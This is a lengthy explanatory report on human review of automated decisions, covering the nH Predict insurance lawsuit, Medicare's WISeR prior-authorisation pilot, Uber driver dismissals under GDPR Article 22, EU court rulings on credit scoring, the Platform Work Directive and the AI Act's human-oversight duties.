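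In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's recommendations (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*). They also cite an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

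The timing fits the allegation, but when naviHealth took over this work in July 2019, it brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool. Its later record suggests that these could matter a great deal, because it refused most requests for two kinds of care apparently without using the tool. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that in June 2024 naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either, and the court accepted this on the evidence before it.

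### The Lokken lawsuit

The case takes its name from Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members sued the insurer in Minnesota in November 2023.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The court can answer this without deciding how many days of rehabilitation Lokken needed. In August 2026, the plaintiffs explained one way of measuring their loss in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). They argue that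 members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums paid for a review process they didn't get.

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth and the records of its internal AI Review Board. The company had offered its criteria for evaluating medical directors, but argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators don't refuse care. Elkins ordered it to produce performance and pay records for both groups, going back to November 2017. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code, data and rules.

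ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that UnitedHealth must identify the staff involved in refusing coverage to 300 members. Those staff could testify about how they actually worked, but the order doesn't decide who is right, and much of the dispute still rests on one side's claims.

| Statement | Basis so far |
|---|---|
| Coordinators used the forecasts to help schedule reviews | UnitedHealth confirms it |
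| naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the forecast | Reports of internal documents |
| naviHealth punished staff who departed from the forecast | The plaintiffs allege it |
| The denial rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7% | A Senate investigation found it |
| Use of the tool led to wrongful refusals | The plaintiffs allege it |
| Physicians made every refusal without relying on the tool | UnitedHealth asserts it and the plaintiffs dispute it |

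On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to represent other members, and no court has ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment.

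### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to ask permission before treating someone. That changed in six states in January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, hired a technology company in each of Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The companies use AI to help assess requests for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for chronic wounds and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. If a provider doesn't ask in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

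Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that the pilot excludes emergencies and treatments where delay could pose a substantial risk, and leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. Software may help assess a request, but a licensed clinician has to make any recommendation not to pay.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, whereas the government pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). CMS argues that the arrangement does not reward refusals. It says the companies have an incentive to get each decision right the first time, and that it can cut their payments or remove them from the pilot if it finds deficiencies (summarised in DLA Piper, 2026). A company also loses its payment for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal.

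The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and began publishing them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%.

A calculation shows why that may be too little. Suppose one company makes 1,000 justified refusals of services that all cost the same, and another makes the same 1,000 plus 200 unjustified ones. If patients appeal 12% of the unjustified refusals and always win, the second company loses payment for 24 of them and still collects for 1,176. After a 10% quality penalty, its income equals full payment for about 1,058 refusals, nearly 6% more than the first company earns. The penalty alone would not deter a company from trying this, though the threat of removal could. The real appeal rate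 in WISeR may also differ from 12%.

Early figures from Texas suggest that physicians were doing more than signing denials. The Texas company approved 62% of requests at first, and 84% in total after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or 58%.

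That 58% isn't the software's error rate. If the software can only approve a request or pass it to a physician, many of the 38 may just have needed a closer look. The figures also don't show whether the 16 refusals were correct. Healthcare Dive compares the Texas figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but a lower rate is to be expected in WISeR because it covers services that CMS selected on suspicion of waste. The figures come from only one state and a short period.

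Results were quite different in other states. In Washington, Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved during the first three months, according to EFF. CMS wrote to the company in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". In Ohio, Innovaccer warned before the launch that its software was not ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. A doctor's chance of approval may therefore have depended partly on which company reviewed requests in the state, though the companies also received different requests.

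### Delays and savings

WISeR companies are supposed to decide within 72 hours. Many requests took longer, and one went unanswered for 83 days. In February, New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Sixteen hospitals in Washington told their state association in April that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone, when the whole procedure used to take about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start, and Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS has since required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the deadline.

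A strict deadline protects patients but can weaken the review. A company with a backlog can hire more clinicians, approve more requests automatically, or have each clinician work faster. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* worry that clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the AI.

The case for the pilot rests on the waste it might prevent. *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the total. These include paperwork errors as well as fraud. Skin substitutes are the clearest target, accounting for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024. The average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Paying such bills without checking them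 also risks wasting money, and a pilot in six states is a reasonable way to find out whether closer checks help.

The pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett found that in the first half of 2026, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the six pilot states relative to the rest of the country, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%. Neprash says in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) that they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The delays may only have postponed some of it, and some doctors may have stopped requesting approval.

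WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could end it sooner. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The GAO also found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, although AI is supposed to assist in the programme. A House committee approved a ban on funding in June, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats, who led the repeal attempt, take control of both houses in January.

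### Why a high reversal rate isn't an error rate

Critics of insurers often cite the share of refusals overturned on appeal. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the Lokken complaint, which based it on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

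Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme but raise the same problem. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to KFF data that HEALTH CARE un-covered repeats. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Two insurers with very different records could both have numbers like these. Suppose each refuses 1,000 requests, and appeal reviewers always decide correctly.

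| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 800 |
| – appealed and reversed | 96 | 96 |
| Correct refusals | 800 | 200 |
| – appealed and upheld | 24 | 24 |
| All appeals | 120 | 120 |
| Share of appeals won | 80% | 80% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 20% | 80% |

At insurer A, nearly half of the wrongly refused patients appeal, compared with 3% of those rightly refused. This could happen if doctors recognise strong cases and appeal only those. At insurer B, 12% of each group appeal, perhaps because the patients are too ill or too poorly informed to judge their chances. The reversal rate equals the error rate among refusals only at insurer B.

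Reversals can also have causes other than a mistake by the first reviewer. A refusal may have been reasonable until a doctor supplied a missing record on appeal. The outcome also depends on who hears the appeal. For inpatient rehabilitation, the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. These figures come from *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG). The tool's own error rate would have to include wrong approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal, and exclude mistakes that a person made without the tool.

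Appeals can still establish a minimum error rate for refusals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these refusals and won 95% of the appeals. For every 10,000 requests, that means 1,200 refusals, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of refusals were wrong. If all 984 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong too, the figure would be 99%.

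naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of its refusals. These numbers justify an investigation, and HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out what was going wrong in the first reviews. They don't show whether nH Predict was responsible. UnitedHealth says that coordinators had stopped using it for decisions about admission in May 2023, a year before these requests.

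### Laws that require a physician's decision

Several states have responded by specifying who must make the decision. Under California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse coverage on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal and exercise independent medical judgment.

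Such laws stop an insurer from leaving the doctor out, and Arizona's wording directly addresses signing in batches. But someone still has to prove that a doctor who signed did not exercise judgment. The same difficulty arises in European law when human involvement is only symbolic. A law about the final decision also does little about the targets set for staff who prepare the cases.

State laws also have limited reach. Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law overrides most of the claims in Lokken, which suggests that state laws may not help members of Medicare Advantage plans much. Those members depend on federal rules and their insurer's written promises.

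### What an auditor could measure

The simplest measure is the time each reviewer spends on a file, which most software can record. A few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of one-second signatures, so an auditor should look at the share of refusals signed faster than anyone could open and read the relevant record. A longer review still doesn't prove that the doctor thought carefully about the case.

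Companies should calculate disagreement rates separately for each reviewer. Suppose physicians approve 58% of the requests that software passes to them, as in Texas, and the company assigns files at random. A physician with 100 files would normally approve between about 48 and 68. One who approves only 5 may be deferring to the software or applying a different standard, and the company should find out which. For a tool like nH Predict, an auditor could also check how many stays end on the forecast day. If far more stays end on that day than on the days just before and after, and facilities without the tool show no such pattern, the forecast is probably influencing decisions.

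If every physician defers to the software, however, their rates will look reassuringly similar. As with scans and rejected job applications, checking whether the refusals are right requires a blind review of a random sample that includes approvals. Two doctors should review each file, using the same records the first reviewer saw, so that missing paperwork isn't counted as bad judgment.

Such a sample would greatly narrow the range of 17% to 99% for nursing-facility refusals. If doctors reviewed 400 of the refusals that nobody had appealed and found 120 wrong, the error rate in that group would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Adding the refusals already reversed on appeal would put the overall share of wrong refusals at about 42%, probably between 38% and 45%. If two doctors each spent 15 minutes on every file, this part of the audit would take 200 hours of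 doctors' time.

Pay is easier to check because it is set out in contracts and bonus plans. The auditor should look at everyone who influences a case, including coordinators and the company itself, because a physician on a fixed salary may still work for a firm that earns more when patients get less care. Medicare could pay WISeR companies for the cost of reviews, as it does its regular contractors. A flat fee per file would remove the reward for denying care but create one for rushing, so it would need checks on review time and accuracy.

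If Medicare wants to keep paying companies a share of savings, it could at least make wrongful refusals unprofitable. If it audited one refusal in 20 at random, a company would have to pay back 20 times its fee for each wrongful refusal the audit found, just to cancel the average gain from making them.

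## Uber's dismissed drivers and the legal test for human involvement

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The appeal court expected Uber to show what its staff had done. By contrast, a patient who suspects that an insurer's doctor signed a refusal without reading the file has to prove it from records the insurer holds.

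The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Whether Article 22 applied depended on what happened between the software's warning and the closure of the account.

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to drivers' records. Uber later explained one of them to a driver. The rule used the number of cancelled trips that had earned him a cancellation fee, the number of trips he had completed, and the ratio of the first to the second. A high ratio can mean that a driver accepts trips he never intends to make, or that he works where passengers often fail to turn up.

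Uber said that each warning went to its operational risk team in Kraków. Internal protocols required staff to consider facts beyond the software's information, and two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and ruled that the closures were not solely automated (summarised in WageIndicator's *March 2021*). It also held that the automatic block at the start of an investigation was too temporary to count. In a separate case that spring, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not defended that case, so the court issued a default judgment without examining the risk team's work.

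### The judgment of April 2023

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the first ruling in the cases of three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had profiled them and closed their accounts solely by automated means.

News reports often shorten the court's reasoning. TaxiPoint, for example, reports a finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* sets out the reasoning more exactly: Uber had not shown that its staff's work amounted to much more than that. The court did not establish that anyone in Kraków signed without looking, and a company with good records of real investigations might have won. (WageIndicator's summary then ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention. This contradicts its own account of the reasoning and matches the outcome of the 2021 ruling instead.)

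Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions or what qualifications they had. No evidence showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a warning before deciding whether to close the account.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court. This standard is not very demanding, since an interviewer can listen and then do what the software recommends. Still, an interview is useful because the driver may be the only person who knows why so many trips were not completed, and a reviewer who sees only the data behind the warning has little chance of finding out.

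The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified giving no explanation of the automated decisions. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). The explanation of the cancellation-fee rule comes from that dispute, and the court considered it sufficient for the time being.

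### What Article 22 prohibits and permits

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Losing an Uber account had a legal effect because it ended the driver's contract, and a similarly significant effect because it cut off the driver's income.

A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

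A person can therefore review a decision before or after it is made. If a reviewer makes a real contribution beforehand, the decision falls outside Article 22. Review after a complaint is a safeguard for a decision that software was allowed to make. This gives companies a reason to prefer nominal review, because a quick signature beforehand, if nobody challenges it, lets them avoid both the prohibition and the safeguards.

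In August 2026, Uber received a much larger penalty when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it €824,990,000 over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to the regulator, no person took part in those decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Unlike the district court in 2021, the regulators treated even a temporary suspension as significant, because a blocked driver earns nothing.

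Uber is appealing. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions. PPC Land notes that the Dutch authority has not published a total, and puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

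Another case could extend Article 22 from dismissals to everyday decisions about pay and trips. The Dutch foundation WIE International argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, that Uber breaks the prohibition whenever software sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses who gets it. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one side's preliminary figures. If the foundation wins, Uber could hardly have a person review each decision, since passengers expect a car within minutes. It would need to rely on one of the exceptions or set pay differently.

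### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Most organisations involve a person at the end of the process, so it matters a great deal how courts treat someone who nearly always follows the software. The EU Court of Justice considered a version of this question in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it disclosed the score and the general method but not the weight of each factor. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

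The EU Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The EU Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which usually doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score. SCHUFA could explain it but would owe the applicant nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

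The loan officer described at the start of this reference may therefore come too late to make a difference. If he refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the credit agency may already have made the legally relevant decision. The Court did not define "draws strongly" or give a percentage, and it left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring. Later cases have applied Article 22 to other companies. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automatic credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

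### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the explanation

People can do little with a right to contest a decision if they don't know why software rejected them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain, in a case brought by an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court,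 which weighs both sides' interests.

For the cancellation-fee rule, an explanation might read: "You received fees for 40 of your last 100 trips, and we investigate anyone above 25." A driver could check those numbers and point out that 20 of the cancellations came from a single evening when the police had closed the road to a stadium. But a fraudulent driver who knew the threshold could stay below it. Uber raised a similar concern in Amsterdam. That is a fair reason to keep some thresholds secret, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a driver which trips looked suspicious.

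### One dismissal under three procedures

Suppose the software gives this driver a warning for fraud, and the platform could deal with it in any of three ways.

| Procedure | Solely automated? | What the driver can demand under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software closes the account at once | Yes | An explanation of the logic. If an exception applies, also a human review afterwards |
| Two employees each confirm the warning within seconds, using only the software's summary | Probably yes | The same, if he can get a court or regulator to look behind the signatures |
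| An employee checks the trips, hears the driver and is free to clear him | Probably no | A copy of his personal data, but perhaps no explanation of the logic |

The platform might defend immediate closure as necessary for its contract with the driver. But if it already employs a team to investigate fraud, it will struggle to argue that only software can do the job. Even if that defence succeeds, the platform must offer the driver human intervention afterwards, and telling the driver that the decision is final would break that rule.

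Quick confirmation resembles the procedure in the Amsterdam case as the court saw it. The second signature adds little, because both employees look at the same summary, which does not mention the closed road. Signing insurance refusals in batches would face the same objection. The driver could also cite SCHUFA, since the employees seem to rely strongly on the warning. However, that case involved two separate companies, and courts may apply it less readily where one company runs both the software and the review.

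A hearing is the safest procedure legally, but statistics alone might not distinguish it from quick confirmation of the software's warnings. Suppose 970 of 1,000 warnings are correct. Careful investigators who made no mistakes would confirm 97% of them, and a court that looked only at this rate might conclude that they relied too heavily on the software. The platform should therefore keep records of what its staff checked, whom they spoke to and why they cleared some drivers. The Amsterdam court asked for similar evidence.

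Oddly, a driver who receives a hearing may have a weaker claim to an explanation of the decision's logic than one whom software dismissed, because the right to that explanation is firmest for decisions covered by Article 22. This seems to have happened in Amsterdam, where the driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost his claim for information. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, fills much of this gap.

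### The Platform Work Directive

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It presumes that people who work through an app are employees if the company directs and controls them, but most of its rules on software also protect self-employed workers. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) sets out those rules.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does comparable harm. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent, so it becomes unlawful for software to close an account immediately, even if the platform offers a review afterwards. It also covers short suspensions like those Uber defended in the Dutch case. A platform that wants to block a suspected fraudster at night will need someone on duty to decide.

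The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Drivers can ask for a named contact and for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, even if it followed a hearing. If a driver asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the driver's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or compensate the driver.

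Platforms also need enough staff with the competence and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or otherwise punish them for doing that job. Few other laws protect the reviewer in this way. Polish job-centre advisers had formal authority to change the algorithm's result, but some of their managers discouraged or prohibited it. The directive would give a platform's reviewer in that position a legal claim. The protection is less useful against indirect pressure, such as hourly targets for closing cases.

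The directive requires a person to take the decision but does not specify how much thought they must give it, so people may still confirm warnings too quickly. Courts could follow the Amsterdam court's reasoning and hold that someone who only confirms a warning hasn't taken a decision. The requirement of competence and authority would support this, though no court has yet ruled on it.

Most EU drivers cannot rely on these rules yet. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. The Brussels Times reported that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" when the deadline arrived. The Commission can now start proceedings that may end in fines, such as the €34 million Germany had to pay in 2025 for its delay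 in implementing the whistle-blower directive. But drivers generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company, so until their countries act they depend mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

### Moving the person to the end

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions entirely by software without relying on one of the old exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", an idea the Amsterdam court had to supply by interpretation. Closing the driver's account immediately could therefore be lawful in London if someone is available afterwards to reconsider it properly, but it would be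 unlawful from the start in an EU country that has adopted the directive.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would replace a general ban with easier conditions for automation. Under the proposal, a company could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision. That would remove the best argument against immediate closure under the GDPR.

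The change has lost support since then. Member states' first compromise text left it out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary of it in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

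### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

The case for such a right rests partly on dignity. An accusation of fraud concerns what someone did and intended, and the accused may reasonably want to answer it before somebody who can understand the answer. The case also rests on contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) complains that writing on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that the main concern should be whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

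Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, disagrees that this amounts to a general right to a human decision. His 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision* finds four possible grounds for such a right insufficient: that people are more accurate, that those affected deserve to take part and receive reasons, that machines reason too poorly or pay too little attention to the individual, and that automated decisions harm others. People can also be biased and opaque, and a human decision may treat someone worse than a good machine would. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also address privacy, discrimination and due process.

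In statistics, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives 1,000 drivers a 90% probability of fraud, about 900 of them are fraudulent. The other 100 are innocent, but calibration alone gives them no way to prove it. If a hearing clears 60 of the innocent drivers and mistakenly clears 45 of the fraudulent ones, it adds 15 correct decisions overall. The benefit is much greater if dismissing an honest driver does more harm than keeping a dishonest one. If the hearing clears only 20 innocent drivers and the same 45 fraudulent ones, it makes the results less accurate, and Huq's argument becomes much stronger.

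Huq wrote mainly about decisions by the state, and his proposal is harder to apply to a platform. To check whether fraud software is well calibrated, someone has to know which drivers committed fraud. If the platform treats every dismissal as proof of fraud, the software will appear to be right every time. To find out, people would have to investigate a sample of cases, including some that the software did not flag.

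An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova supports part of Huq's scepticism about human review. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, they describe how 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or a person, and the researchers told them both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions.

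The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and their adjustments to it were smaller. They therefore failed as an "emergency brake", in Sele and Chugunova's phrase, when correction could have helped most. A company that adds a reviewer to make its software more acceptable could increase its staff's trust in decisions while making those decisions worse.

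However, the experiment measured acceptance only among the people using the model, and nobody asked the test-takers whether they would rather have a person judge them. The students also could learn nothing beyond a short profile. The two employees who confirm a warning from the software's summary are in much the same position, so the result is good evidence against relying on them. It is less relevant to a hearing, where the driver can tell the reviewer about the closed road and show that 20 of his cancellations happened on the same evening.

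## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to prepare for human oversight of a high-risk AI system before anyone uses it. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to individual decisions already made. When a dismissed driver relies on it, the court asks whether a person took a real part in the dismissal. The AI Act's oversight duty covers only high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and affect its safety. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

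Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the responsibilities of providers, which develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority. If a manufacturer buys software that ranks CVs, the software company is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says chatbots that answer employees' general questions are much less likely to be high-risk than tools that rank job applicants.

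### What the provider must build

Article 14 first requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For the CV tool, the main risk is discrimination, and a foreseeable misuse is to reject everyone outside the top 50 without opening their files. Under paragraph 3, the safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

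Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples for the CV tool do not come from the Act.

| The reviewer must be able to | What this could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Accuracy figures for different kinds of job, and an alert when shortlisting rates for men and women diverge |
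| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder, or a screen that hides the rank until she has judged the CV |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to open rejected applications and move one to the shortlist |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A button that halts the ranking before any rejection emails go out |

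The overseer's power to reverse an output is probably the one that matters most to job applicants. A tool that shows the recruiter only a shortlist gives her no way to reinstate anyone it rejected, so it arguably falls short of Article 14. But the Act doesn't say how many rejected applications she should open, and a tool with an override button would satisfy the wording even if she never used it.

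Explanations meant to help overseers interpret a system's output can also mislead them. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose less accurately when a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. A provider that adds explanations to meet the third requirement could therefore make the second harder to meet.

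Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, for example by matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each of two officers would reject 40% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm only 36% of the false matches (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% for one officer alone. If the second officer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 60%. The EDPS also distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and two people who assess the case without knowing each other's view. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 5% of true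 matches, at least one of two independent officers will reject nearly 10% of them.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. But police officers seem to need such a check. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

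### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets out the manufacturer's duties. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must also monitor the tool, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed poses a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. If it also used the tool on its own staff, for example for promotions, it would have to tell them and their representatives beforehand.

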